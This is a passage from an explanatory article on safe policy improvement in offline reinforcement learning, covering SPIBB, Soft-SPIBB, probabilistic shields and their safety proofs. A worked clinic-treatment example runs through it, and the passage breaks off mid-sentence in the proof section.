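# Safe policy improvement from a single known baseline policy in offline reinforcement learning

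## What the guarantee promises and what it assumes

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose a sequence of actions to collect as much reward as possible. An organisation already uses a decision rule, such as a treatment protocol or the script of an automated telephone line, and keeps a log of its decisions and their outcomes. It wants to find a better rule using only that log, with a statistical assurance that the new rule will do no worse than the current one. It may not test the new rule on real patients or callers first. Researchers call learning under this restriction offline reinforcement learning, though many papers use the older name, batch reinforcement learning.

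*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) describes the typical case as a hospital, company or investor that has data from its current strategy and a manager who will usually refuse to deploy an untested one without some guarantee of how it compares. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) adds cases where a mistake stays in effect for a long time. Its examples are software on many separate devices that the maker cannot patch quickly, and crop management and clinical tests, where a treatment's outcome may take years to appear.

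### A decision process and its log

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(x′ | x, a), rewards R(x, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the decision-maker observes the state x, takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state x′, whose probability depends only on x and a. The classical theory assumes few enough states and actions to list in a table. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) note in *Deep SPI* that existing guarantees still largely concern this offline, tabular case.

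For example, suppose a clinic treats an infection with either a standard or an alternative drug. Every patient arrives in the state "mild". If the drug works, the patient recovers, the clinic records a reward of 1 and the episode ends. If it fails, the patient returns for a second visit in the state "severe". A second failure ends the episode with a transfer to hospital and no reward. With γ = 0.9, a recovery at the first visit counts for 1 and a recovery at the second for 0.9.

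A policy π gives, for each state, a probability π(a | x) to each action. The clinic's current policy, π_b, prescribes the standard drug to every mild patient. To severe patients it prescribes the standard drug 399 times in 400 and the alternative once in 400, at random. One patient's full sequence of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of the rewards, Σ γᵗ rₜ. The value V(x) of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward, and Q(x, a) is the expected return when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards. The two satisfy

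V(x) = Σₐ π(a | x) Q(x, a), with Q(x, a) = R(x, a) + γ Σₓ′ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′).

The performance of a policy π in a process M, written ρ(π, M), is its value at the initial state. V_max is a known upper limit on the size of any return. It is at most R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest single reward. In the clinic, V_max is 1 because a patient recovers at most once.

The clinic does not know the true process, M*, but it has a dataset D, here the records of 1,000 patients. From D it can count how often each action occurred in each state, N(x, a), and how often each successor state followed. Dividing the second count by the first gives an estimated transition probability, and averaging the observed rewards gives an estimated reward. Replacing the true quantities with these estimates gives the estimated model M̂, also called the maximum-likelihood MDP. Suppose the true chances of recovery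 and the contents of D are as follows.

| State and drug | True chance of recovery | Patients in the log | Recoveries in the log | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, standard | 0.60 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 |
| Mild, alternative | 0.50 | 0 | none | no estimate |
| Severe, standard | 0.50 | 399 | 200 | 0.501 |
| Severe, alternative | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Under the current policy a severe patient has a value of 0.499, so the policy's true performance is 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.499 = 0.780. The second row has a count of zero, which gives no estimate, so it needs a convention. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, disable an action in the estimated model wherever the log contains no example of it.

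### The lucky action

The simplest way to use the log, computing the best policy for M̂ as if it were M*, can produce a policy worse than the baseline. In the last row of the clinic's table, the one severe patient who received the alternative drug happened to recover, so the estimated chance of recovery is 100 percent, against 50 percent for the standard drug. The best policy in M̂ therefore gives the alternative to every severe patient. Its performance is 0.6 + 0.36 × 1 = 0.96 in M̂ but only 0.6 + 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.672 in M*, below the 0.780 that the clinic already had.

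If that one patient had not recovered, which was four times as likely, the estimate would have been zero and done no such damage, because the optimization would not have chosen the alternative drug. Maximization favors actions whose values are overestimated, and it is more likely to find one when there are many rarely tried actions. With ten such actions, each tried once and each with a true success rate of one in five, the probability that at least one looks perfect is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.

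The false estimate for the second visit also raises the apparent value of the first, because the value of a state depends on the values of its successors. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the same mechanism in general terms, in which a learned policy may choose actions that are weakly represented in the data, their value estimates can then rest on extrapolation, and the error can propagate through learning.

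Laroche and colleagues saw this happen in a simulated grid of 25 cells with four actions, where the agent moves in the requested direction only 75 percent of the time and earns a reward for reaching the far corner. Their existing policy had a performance of 0.4, and the best possible policy 0.6. They ran the experiment 100,000 times, each time generating a new dataset, training a policy on it and computing that policy's performance. Optimizing the estimated model beat the existing policy on average, but the gain did not rise steadily with the size of the dataset, and the worst one percent of runs were very poor, at times even with very large datasets. They attribute this to actions that the data-collecting policy takes very rarely, which leave some state-action pairs with only one or two observations even in a large dataset. A second experiment supports this explanation. When they collected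 the data with a policy that picked actions uniformly at random, the gain no longer varied irregularly with dataset size, and plain optimization became safe with 100 trajectories.

The available theory gives only a weak guarantee for plain optimization. Petrik and colleagues prove that the best policy in the estimated model falls short of the optimal policy by at most 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest estimation error over all state-action pairs. The error for a pair is the sum of the absolute differences between its estimated and true transition probabilities. For the alternative drug in the severe state, that sum is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The clinic's numbers then give a bound of 288, although the return cannot exceed 1. A single pair with one observation is enough to make the bound uninformative, however well the clinic knows the others. Petrik and colleagues also state that the best policy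 in the estimated model is not guaranteed to be safe.

### The criterion

A method for safe policy improvement has to return a policy π that satisfies

P( ρ(π, M*) ≥ ρ(π_b, M*) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true performance of the new policy π is no more than ζ below that of the baseline policy π_b. The user chooses the allowed loss ζ and the failure probability δ directly, or they follow from other choices. The true process M* is fixed, so the randomness comes from the log, since a different thousand patients would have led to a different π. With ζ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the clinic asks for a procedure that returns a policy worth at least 0.730 in at least 95% of repetitions of logging and training.

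Plain optimization fails this test. About 37 percent of 1,000-patient logs contain exactly one severe patient on the alternative drug, and in a fifth of those logs the patient recovers. Plain optimization then chooses the policy worth 0.672. This happens in about 7 percent of logs, which exceeds the permitted 5 percent even without counting other accidents.

Papers define the guarantee differently. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian version, the percentile criterion, in which the log is fixed and the probability is over the processes that could have produced it. Petrik and colleagues allow no slack and define a safe policy as one whose true performance is guaranteed to be no worse than the baseline's. The version with ζ is now the common one, though it guarantees less than the word "improvement" in the field's name implies. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), who also use it in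 *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that improvement is not certain because ζ is a slack parameter.

The clinic could satisfy the criterion by returning π_b unchanged, so the criterion only makes sense as a constraint on a search for something better. Laroche and colleagues therefore maximize performance in the estimated model, subject to losing at most ζ against the baseline in every process compatible with the data. Requiring enough observations of every state-action pair would be one way to meet the constraint. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) observe in *More for Less* that the sample sizes prescribed by the theory are often too large for practical use, so practitioners set the required count by hand.

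The guarantee also assumes that the new policy will run in the same environment where the log was collected. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, warn that their guarantees become approximate when this assumption fails. They give the example of online advertising, where companies commonly retrain their ad-selection policy every day because users and circumstances change. A new strain of the infection would likewise make the clinic's guarantee approximate, and data collected before the strain appeared could not reveal the change.

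Here, "safe" means "not worse on the recorded reward", not "harmless". The clinic's reward counts only recoveries, so a new policy that cures the same share of patients but damages more kidneys still satisfies the criterion. The criterion also concerns an expected value over all patients, so a policy that helps many of them slightly and harms a few badly can pass. If the current treatment is dangerous, a policy that matches it is dangerous too. Laroche and colleagues call safety an overloaded term in reinforcement learning and list other uses of it, such as the ability to interrupt a system or exploration in a hazardous environment. Galesloot and colleagues object that the standard method assumes a safe baseline and gives no bound on the actual safety of the result. They add a shield, which removes actions with too high a worst-case probability of leading to an unsafe state. The shield requires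 a list of the unsafe states and knowledge of which transitions are possible, neither of which an ordinary log contains.

### One policy in three roles

In the classical setting, the term "the baseline policy" combines three assumptions: one policy collected all the data, the analyst knows its action probabilities in every state, and the new policy must improve on that same policy. Wienhöft and colleagues, for instance, start with a policy π_b and a dataset of paths generated under it, and look for a policy that improves on π_b. The three assumptions usually hold together when an organisation replaces its own software, but they can fail separately, and each gives the analyst something different.

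Take first the fact that π_b collected the whole log and is also the standard of comparison. Its performance can then be read off the logged returns, without any model of the process. In the clinic, 600 patients have a return of 1, another 201 have a return of 0.9 and the remaining 199 have a return of 0, so the average is 0.781. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, limits the error. For n independent returns between 0 and 1, the average lies within

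√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true performance with probability at least 1 − δ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 this is 0.043, which places the performance of π_b between 0.738 and 0.824. The number of states and the length of the trajectories do not enter into the calculation, provided that the returns stay between 0 and 1. Precision is expensive, though: halving the interval takes four times as many patients. For the alternative drug in the severe state, with n = 1, the same formula gives a margin of 1.36, wider than the whole range of possible values.

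In Thomas and colleagues' method, the user names a performance level, and the algorithm returns a policy below that level with probability at most δ. In their experiments, they set the level to an empirical estimate of the initial policy's performance, which can be wrong. If the clinic's thousand patients had been unlucky and averaged 0.74, a new policy worth 0.74 could pass although the current one is worth 0.78. Using the upper end of the interval instead guards against this. However, Petrik and colleagues criticise tests that compare a pessimistic estimate of the new policy with an optimistic estimate of the old one, because under large uncertainty even the baseline may fail when compared with itself. The clinic's current policy would fail such a test, since its lower limit of 0.738 is below its upper limit of 0.824. A method that evaluates both policies in the same candidate process and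 considers only the difference avoids this problem.

Collecting the data with a single baseline also determines their coverage, meaning how well they include the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Petrik and colleagues rely on this in their approximate algorithm, which treats the transition probabilities under the baseline's own actions as free of error, partly because the data often come from running the baseline. Laroche and colleagues object that this is very restrictive. When the baseline gives every action some probability, as it does in all their experiments, the simplification means trusting the entire estimated model, including its estimates for actions that look good only by chance. Laroche and colleagues claim only that collecting data with the baseline ensures that the log contains the trajectories the baseline prefers.

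Even that modest version is useful, as the clinic example shows. The estimate for the alternative drug in the severe state is wrong by 0.8. This error inflates the estimated performance of a policy that gives the drug to every severe patient by 0.288, but that of π_b, which gives it to one severe patient in 400, by only 0.0007. The data a policy collects are sparse mostly for state-action pairs it rarely visits, and errors there have little effect on its own estimated value.

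The analyst needs the action probabilities for a different reason, which is to copy the baseline where there are too few data to judge an action. SPIBB, the algorithm of Laroche and colleagues, does this. In the clinic, it would keep giving the alternative drug to one severe patient in 400 and change the policy only for well-observed state-action pairs. The analyst therefore needs a function that returns the baseline's probabilities for any state, including states that appear in the log once or never. Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that competing methods need only the baseline's performance, but they consider their own requirement more natural because the purpose is to improve an existing policy. The requirement suits the cases they have in mind, a policy trained in a simulator and then run in its real environment or a dialogue system that experts designed by hand, but it suits the clinic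 much less well if the "policy" is the habit of a dozen physicians who never wrote down when they prescribe the alternative drug.

Known probabilities also provide the denominators of importance weights, which make it possible to evaluate a new policy on trajectories from an old one. The importance weight of a logged trajectory is

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | xₜ) / π_b(aₜ | xₜ),

the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the policy that produced it. The average of weight times return is then an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance, so long as the old policy gives some probability to every action that the new one may take. Suppose that the clinic evaluates the policy which gives the alternative to all severe patients. The patients who recovered at the first visit have weight 1, the single patient on the alternative drug has weight 400, and the 399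 severe patients on the standard drug have weight 0. The estimate is (600 × 1 + 400 × 0.9)/1,000 = 0.96, the same false figure as before. Weights correct for how seldom π_b chose the drug, not for luck, so a user still has to put a confidence bound around the estimate. But if the clinic had wrongly believed that π_b gives the alternative to one severe patient in 200, the weight would have been 200 and the estimate 0.78. An error in one small probability moves the result by 0.18.

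Thomas and colleagues need these denominators, but their dataset can come from many policies, as long as each trajectory is labeled with the policy that generated it. A mixed log is much harder to handle when nobody can identify the policies behind it.

The last of the three assumptions is that the baseline is also the policy that collected the data. The comparison is therefore based on the part of the process that the data cover best. This assumption also provides a fallback. Petrik and colleagues look for the policy whose smallest advantage over the baseline, across all processes compatible with the data, is as large as possible. The baseline has zero advantage over itself in every process, so the solution's smallest advantage is never negative, and an analyst who finds nothing better can keep the baseline.

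Both benefits depend on the choice of comparator, the policy that the new one is guaranteed to match or beat. When several unknown policies produced the log, it is not obvious which of them to use. Even with a single known π_b, the comparator could be someone else's policy. Suppose the clinic's owners ask for a rule at least as good as that of a neighbouring hospital, which gives the alternative drug to every severe patient. Only one patient in the log was treated according to the hospital's rule at a second visit, and that patient recovered, so the rule's value under the estimated model is 0.96. If the clinic required a policy to reach 0.96, it would reject every available policy, including its own, even though its own is actually better than the hospital's by about 0.11.

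## Improving a known baseline step by step

When one known policy collected all the logged data and is also the policy to beat, an analyst can improve it using Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping (SPIBB), a method from Laroche and colleagues that makes only a small change to ordinary optimization. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline where data are scarce, not the statistical resampling technique.

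### The procedure

SPIBB needs the log, the baseline's action probabilities and a count threshold N∧.

1. Count N(x, a) for every state-action pair and compute M̂.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than N∧ observations as uncertain. The marked pairs form the bootstrapped set.
3. Take the baseline as the current policy and compute its values Q(x, a) in M̂.
4. In each state, copy the baseline's probability for every uncertain action. Add up the baseline's probabilities for the other actions and give the whole sum to the one with the highest Q.
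5. Compute the values of the new policy in M̂ and return to step 4, until the policy stops changing.

Without the copying in step 4, this loop would be policy iteration, a standard way to solve a Markov decision process. The steps must be repeated because the value of an action depends on what the policy does afterwards, so a change in one state can alter the best choice in the states that lead to it. Laroche and colleagues prove that the loop ends with the best policy in M̂ among those that copy the baseline on uncertain pairs. They also prove that this policy meets the safety criterion, with an allowed loss ζ that depends on N∧, provided the baseline generated the log. The copying adds almost no computing time.

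With N∧ = 10, both of the clinic's pairs that involve the alternative drug are uncertain. Mild patients keep receiving the standard drug because the baseline never gives them anything else. For severe patients, SPIBB copies the baseline's probability of 1/400 for the alternative and gives the remaining 399/400 to the only well-observed action, the standard drug. SPIBB therefore returns the baseline, worth 0.780, whereas plain optimization returned a policy worth 0.672.

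SPIBB can change the policy only in a state with at least two well-observed actions, and the clinic's log contains no such state. Laroche and colleagues give an example of one with four actions, of which a₁ and a₄ are uncertain. They use it to compare the procedure above, Π_b-SPIBB, with a relaxed version, Π≤b-SPIBB.

| Action | Estimated value Q | Enough data? | Baseline | Π_b-SPIBB | Π≤b-SPIBB |
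|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| a₄ | 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Π_b-SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities of 0.1 for a₁ and 0.2 for a₄. The remaining 0.7 goes to a₃, the better of the two well-observed actions. At the current estimates, this raises the average value in the state from 2.6 to 3.0. Giving all the probability to a₄ would raise it to 4 if the estimate for a₄ were correct, but the log contains too few examples of a₄ to tell.

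The relaxed version may lower an uncertain action's probability below the baseline's but may not raise it above. It assigns probability to actions in order of estimated value, starting with the highest. Action a₄ comes first, but it is uncertain, so it gets only the baseline's 0.2. Action a₃ comes next and has enough data, so it gets the remaining 0.8. This leaves nothing for a₁, and the average value rises to 3.2.

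Π≤b-SPIBB has no proof of safety. It can remove a good action because of a single bad outcome, just as plain optimization erred because of a single good one. In the clinic this would do little harm, because the baseline rarely uses the alternative drug. It could do more harm in a state where the baseline divides most of its probability among rarely observed actions. Laroche and colleagues nevertheless found the relaxed version safer in their experiments than the version with a proof, and better in most scenarios. They note that an organisation that repeats the cycle of logging and training may be an exception, because it may want to keep trying uncertain actions to learn about them.

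### Results on small problems

Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with other methods in the 25-cell gridworld described earlier (baseline 0.4, optimum 0.6), on datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories. They report both the mean over the 100,000 repetitions and the average of the worst 1 percent of runs (the conditional value at risk). The mean alone would hide the rare, very poor runs that a safety guarantee is meant to prevent.

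Π≤b-SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in its worst 1 percent of runs. Π_b-SPIBB did slightly worse, falling below the baseline only with a low threshold and datasets of 10 trajectories. With N∧ = 20, both versions were more conservative but still came close to the optimum on large datasets.

The strongest competitor was the reward-adjusted MDP, from Petrik and colleagues. It subtracts κ/√N(x, a) from the estimated reward, so that rarely tried actions look worse, and then optimizes as usual. With κ = 0.003 it matched Π≤b-SPIBB on average, although some of its runs on small datasets were catastrophic. At 0.002 or less, it performed about as well as plain optimization. At 0.004 or more, the learned policy avoided the region around the goal, where the data were sparse. The method's theory gives a κ of about 100 for this problem, more than 30,000 times the value that worked. A user without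 access to the true environment would have had little chance of finding 0.003.

Optimizing for the worst Markov decision process consistent with the data failed in a similar way. The resulting policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the data contained the most transitions, instead of heading for the goal. Optimizing absolute worst-case performance penalizes every poorly known region, even one that the baseline already crosses successfully, whereas SPIBB keeps the baseline's behavior there.

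The gridworld is a single problem with a single baseline. Laroche and colleagues therefore also generated random decision processes with 50 states and four actions, each action leading to one of four possible successors. The only reward is 1 for reaching a terminal state, which they chose to be as hard to reach as possible. They set the baseline's performance to

ρ(π_b, M) = η ρ(π*, M) + (1 − η) ρ(π̃, M),

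where π* is the optimal policy and π̃ picks actions uniformly at random. A baseline with η = 0.1 is thus barely better than chance, and one with η = 0.9 is nearly optimal.

For the strong baseline, SPIBB with N∧ = 10 was the only method whose worst runs remained acceptable. On average, the reward-adjusted method finished between the two versions of SPIBB, and plain optimization was close behind. Results are normalized so that the baseline scores 0 and the optimum scores 1. Even SPIBB can score below 0, since its guarantee allows some loss. Because the strong baseline is close to the optimum, this scale makes small losses look large. For example, if the optimum is 0.6 and random choice scores 0.1, the strong baseline scores 0.55, and a normalized result of −0.5 means a true performance of 0.525.

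SPIBB did worse than simpler methods when the baseline was weak. At η = 0.1, plain optimization and the reward-adjusted method had the best averages and were also the safest, while SPIBB improved little on small datasets and caught up only on larger ones. Almost any sensible change improves a nearly random policy, and such a policy also tries every action often, so fewer estimates are misleading. SPIBB still copies the baseline's poor choices wherever counts are below the threshold. Its protection is most useful when the current policy is already good, which is also when plain optimization can most easily make things worse.

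### A budget instead of a threshold

Part of this caution comes from the threshold itself. With N∧ = 10, nine observations of an action forbid any change to its probability and a tenth permits any change at all. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, requires that in every state x

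Σₐ e(x, a) |π(a | x) − π_b(a | x)| ≤ ε.

The error e(x, a) bounds how far the estimates for the pair may be from the truth, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(x, a). The user chooses the budget ε. Each shift of probability uses part of this budget, and a shift involving a rarely observed action uses more.

Suppose that in the four-action example the error is 2 for the uncertain actions and 0.2 for the others, which corresponds to a hundredfold difference in counts. Moving all of a₂'s 0.4 probability to a₃ uses 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.16 of the budget, and moving a₁'s 0.1 to a₃ uses 0.1 × (2 + 0.2) = 0.22. Together these moves use up a budget of ε = 0.38 and give the same policy as Π≤b-SPIBB. With ε = 0.56, the best permitted policy gives 0.7 to a₃ and 0.3 to a₄, for an average value of 3.3. This policy uses a₄ more often than the baseline does, which both versions of SPIBB rule out.

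Π_b-SPIBB is the special case of this constraint in which the error is infinite for uncertain pairs and ε/2 for all others. The infinite error forces the policy to keep the baseline's probabilities for uncertain pairs. It can change the other probabilities freely because the absolute changes within a state sum to at most 2.

Nadjahi and colleagues solve the constrained step exactly with linear programming, or approximately with a faster rule. The fast rule moves probability from the lowest-value action to the action that offers the largest gain in value per unit of error, then repeats this with the next-worst action until the budget runs out. In their tests, it was quicker than Π_b-SPIBB and took about twice as long as plain optimization. The exact solution performed slightly better on average but was slightly less safe, so they saw no reason to use the slower computation.

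On random decision processes with a strong baseline, the approximate version clearly beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1 percent of runs. Even in the worst 0.1 percent, it fell below the baseline only for η = 0.9 with fewer than 20 trajectories, and then only slightly. But this test favored less cautious methods. Nadjahi and colleagues added a second, easier goal after constructing the baseline to show that Soft-SPIBB is less conservative. The baseline was therefore good at reaching the wrong goal, so an algorithm that acts on modest evidence had more to gain than in the original experiment.

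Soft-SPIBB is also supported only by experiments, because Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) that its claimed proof of safety fails. They built provably safe variants, but a heuristic variant without a proof performed best among all the SPIBB algorithms on their two benchmarks. Similarly, the relaxed Π≤b-SPIBB lacks a guarantee but had performed better than the version with one.

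### From tables to a neural network

Counting works only when the same state recurs. Laroche and colleagues also tested SPIBB on a simulated helicopter whose state is its position and velocity in two dimensions, so almost no state occurs twice. The pilot chooses among nine thrust combinations. An episode ends when the helicopter exceeds a speed limit, which gives a reward of −1, or when it leaves the flight area, which gives a reward between −1 and 10 depending on its distance from a target corner. Random noise disturbs position and velocity.

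For this task they used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to predict Q. Ordinary DQN training compares the prediction for each logged transition with the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. SPIBB-DQN replaces this target with

y = r + γ [ Σ_U π_b(a′ | x′) Q(x′, a′) + (Σ_K π_b(a′ | x′)) · max_K Q(x′, a′) ],

where U contains the uncertain actions in the next state x′ and K the well-observed ones. This is step 4 of the procedure written as a training target, and in a finite process with exact counts it leads to the same policy. In place of a count, Laroche and colleagues add up the similarity of the current state to every logged state in which the pilot took the same action. The similarity is 1 for an identical state and falls to 0 at a distance of 1.

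They generated 20 datasets of each size and trained 15 networks on each, for 300 runs per setting. The baseline came from a DQN they trained online and stopped before it converged. Ordinary DQN training on 10,000 logged transitions produced policies that were much worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10 percent of runs scored −1, the lowest possible result. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline's average with any threshold N∧ of 1 or more, and its worst 10 percent of runs also beat it from N∧ = 8 upward. Nadjahi and colleagues later ran a Soft-SPIBB version on the same task, which did better than SPIBB-DQN on both measures and depended less on its setting. At their best settings, both methods did better in their worst 10 percent of runs than the baseline did on average.

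These results have no guarantee, because the proof does not account for the network's approximation errors or the substitute for counts. The similarity measure also suits this task particularly well, because states with similar positions and velocities evolve in similar ways. For dialogue or medical records, an analyst would first have to work out which states are similar.

In a further experiment, as Laroche and colleagues reduced the noise, the baseline flew better and SPIBB-DQN improved on it less. In a nearly deterministic environment, one observation is enough to learn almost everything about an action, but a count threshold still requires several.

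### Choosing N∧

At N∧ = 0 SPIBB is the same as plain optimization, and at N∧ = ∞ it returns the baseline. In the clinic example, the number of severe patients who receive the alternative drug varies from log to log and averages 1. SPIBB returns the harmful policy when that number reaches N∧ and the drug happens to look better than the standard one. With N∧ = 1, which excludes only actions that never occur, this happens in about 12 percent of logs. With N∧ = 2 it happens in about 4 percent, just within the clinic's limit of 5, and with N∧ = 3 in less than 1 percent.

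Higher thresholds make the clinic slower to learn. Even if the alternative drug cured every severe patient, a threshold of 10 would prevent any change until the log held about 10,000 patients, because only one patient in a thousand receives the drug under the baseline. The clinic could shorten the wait by prescribing the alternative more often, but that would mean experimenting on patients.

The published experiments use low thresholds, typically between 3 and 20, far below what the proof requires for a useful guarantee. Nadjahi and colleagues set N∧ = 10 for SPIBB on the random processes because it seemed the best compromise in a search where average performance rose as safety fell. The exact value may matter little within a reasonable range. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) reports stable performance over a wide range of settings for SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB,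 with an occasional trade-off between a higher average and a lower variance. The corresponding range for ε in Soft-SPIBB on the random processes was 0.5 to 2.

All these researchers could compute the true performance of each trained policy and compare settings directly. An analyst with only a log can imitate the search by treating the estimated model as the true environment, generating many artificial logs from it with the baseline, and running SPIBB on each with several thresholds. But in the clinic's estimated model, the alternative drug cures every severe patient, so a low threshold would score well in the simulation for finding this false cure. The analyst should therefore repeat the exercise with the rare actions set to pessimistic values.

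In such a simulation, if the threshold is too low, the worst runs fall below the baseline even though the average still looks good. If the threshold is too high, the resulting policies are almost identical to the baseline, even on large datasets. The analyst can catch this second problem early by computing the share of logged decisions made in states with at least two well-observed actions. Where that share is close to zero, Π_b-SPIBB can change almost nothing. In the clinic, that share is zero for any threshold above 1.

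### Protection from unsafe states

Even a well-chosen threshold protects only the expected return. In May 2026, Galesloot and colleagues added a shield to SPIBB that is meant to keep the policy out of unsafe states as well. The user supplies the unsafe states, the possible transitions and a set of acceptable end states, and the method estimates the remaining risk from the log.

It puts a Hoeffding interval around each estimated transition probability. The formula is the one that bounded the clinic's average return, with n replaced by N(x, a) and δ replaced by the total failure probability divided by the number of possible transitions. For every action, it then computes the probability of entering an unsafe state before an acceptable end state, assuming the least favorable probabilities within the intervals and the safest choices after that action. The shield removes any action whose risk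 exceeds a limit θ.

Suppose the clinic adds kidney failure as an unsafe state that either drug might cause at either visit, and counts both recovery and transfer to hospital as acceptable ends. This makes 12 possible transitions. With a total failure probability of 0.1, the margin for the standard drug in the severe state, which has 399 observations, is 0.083. If θ = 0.2, the drug remains available as long as no more than 46 of those patients had kidney failure. For the alternative drug, which has one observation, the margin exceeds 1, so the worst case is certain kidney failure and the shield removes the drug.

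The shield also applies to the baseline. It divides the baseline's probabilities for removed actions equally among the permitted ones, so the clinic's shielded baseline gives every severe patient the standard drug. SPIBB then runs as before, except that it copies the shielded baseline and treats every removed action as uncertain, however often it occurs in the log. The performance guarantee therefore compares the new policy with the shielded baseline. If the shield has removed a risky but profitable action, the new policy may earn less than the organisation's current one.

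The shield guarantees only that, with high probability, each permitted action leaves open a continuation whose risk is at most θ. The learned policy does not have to follow that continuation, and the calculation excludes risks already taken, so a long series of permitted actions can have a total risk above θ.

Galesloot and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded versions of SPIBB on four problems, with 1,000 runs each. The problems were random processes with five trap states, a boat near a waterfall, an icy 8 × 8 grid with holes, and a simplified Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. They set the threshold N∧ to 7 for the boat and 3 for the other problems, and estimated the baseline from the log instead of assuming it was known. They also tested a shield on DUIPI, an algorithm that lowers an action's value according to the estimated variance of that value.

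On small datasets, the shielded versions generally did better on average and in the worst 1 percent of runs, where the gains were larger. On large datasets, the difference mostly disappeared. The clearest gain was in the maze, where the worst 1 percent of shielded runs outperformed the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On the icy grid, shielded policies trained on little data usually avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal, while the unshielded ones missed the goal and also took unsafe actions.

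Some of this advantage comes from the user's list of unsafe states and possible transitions, which the unshielded methods did not have. For a random process with 50 states, four actions and four successors per action, the interval after five observations is about ± 0.98, so the data provide almost no information. On such small datasets, the shield depends mainly on the user's list. The comparison shows that this knowledge is valuable when it exists, but it does not show that a shield extracts more from the log alone.

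The benchmarks also give every unsafe state a negative reward, and Galesloot and colleagues judge safety largely by whether the return is negative. However, a policy with a positive return can still occasionally visit unsafe states. Because the reward already penalizes those states, the experiments don't test a shield where it is needed most, against harms that the reward does not record, such as the clinic's kidney failures.

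The limit θ is as hard to set as N∧. Galesloot and colleagues used the same value for all dataset sizes and chose one that worked for small datasets. As the data grew, the intervals narrowed, more actions passed the test, and on some problems the shielded baseline became worse. A stricter limit would have prevented this, but on small datasets it could have left some states with no permitted action. In such states, their implementation permits the action closest to the limit and any others of similar risk, and the guarantee no longer applies.

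## Why the proof needs the baseline's own data, and how much

SPIBB copies the baseline on uncertain actions, but it still evaluates those actions in the estimated model M̂ and uses the resulting values to choose among the well-observed actions that lead to them. A lucky observation can therefore still cause a bad choice. The safety proof of Laroche and colleagues has to show that such errors stay small in total, which it does by regrouping the logged data in a way that works only if the baseline collected it.

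### Joining each action to what follows

All the policies that SPIBB may return give the same probabilities to the uncertain actions, so they differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the well-observed ones. Laroche and colleagues therefore combine each well-observed action with the uncertain actions that directly follow it into an option, a short course of behavior that a policy selects as a unit.

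An option starts with a well-observed action a in a state x. Suppose the baseline gives well-observed actions a total probability of 0.9 in the next state. With probability 0.9, the option ends there and the policy makes a new choice. With probability 0.1, the option continues with one of the uncertain actions, chosen in proportion to the baseline's probabilities, and the same rule applies in the following state.

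In the clinic with N∧ = 10, the only uncertain action the baseline ever takes is the alternative drug for severe patients. The option starting with the standard drug for a mild patient has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome of the option | True probability | Share in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery at the first visit | 0.6000 | 0.600 |
| Return as severe, new choice | 0.3990 | 0.399 |
| Return as severe, alternative drug, recovery | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
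| Return as severe, alternative drug, hospital | 0.0008 | 0 |

The absolute differences between the two columns add up to 0.0016. For the alternative drug on its own, the same sum was 1.6. The error is a thousand times smaller because the baseline gives the alternative drug to only one mild patient in a thousand.

### From options to a guarantee

Each time the log shows action a in state x, the baseline's later decisions complete the option. If the action occurs at least N∧ times, the log therefore holds at least N∧ samples of the option. A standard inequality for estimated distributions then limits the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of absolute differences is at most

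e = √( (2/N∧) · ln( 2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ ) )

for all options at once, where |X| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The factor |X||A| appears because the limit has to hold for every state-action pair simultaneously. The factor 2^|X| appears because the inequality covers every possible set of end states. A matching limit applies to the rewards.

SPIBB computes values from M̂ by chaining one-step estimates together, but the inequality applies to the observed frequencies of whole options. In their brief published argument, Laroche and colleagues treat the chained estimates and the observed frequencies as interchangeable.

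The next step turns errors in options into errors in performance. At each choice, the wrong transition probabilities and the wrong rewards can each shift the expected return by up to e·V_max. Later choices count with weights γ, γ² and so on, and all the weights together sum to 1/(1 − γ). For every allowed policy π, therefore,

|ρ(π, M*) − ρ(π, M̂)| ≤ 2e·V_max / (1 − γ).

The baseline is itself an allowed policy, since it agrees with itself on the uncertain actions. The inequality thus applies to the baseline as well as to SPIBB's policy, and the two errors add up. SPIBB's policy π therefore meets the safety criterion with

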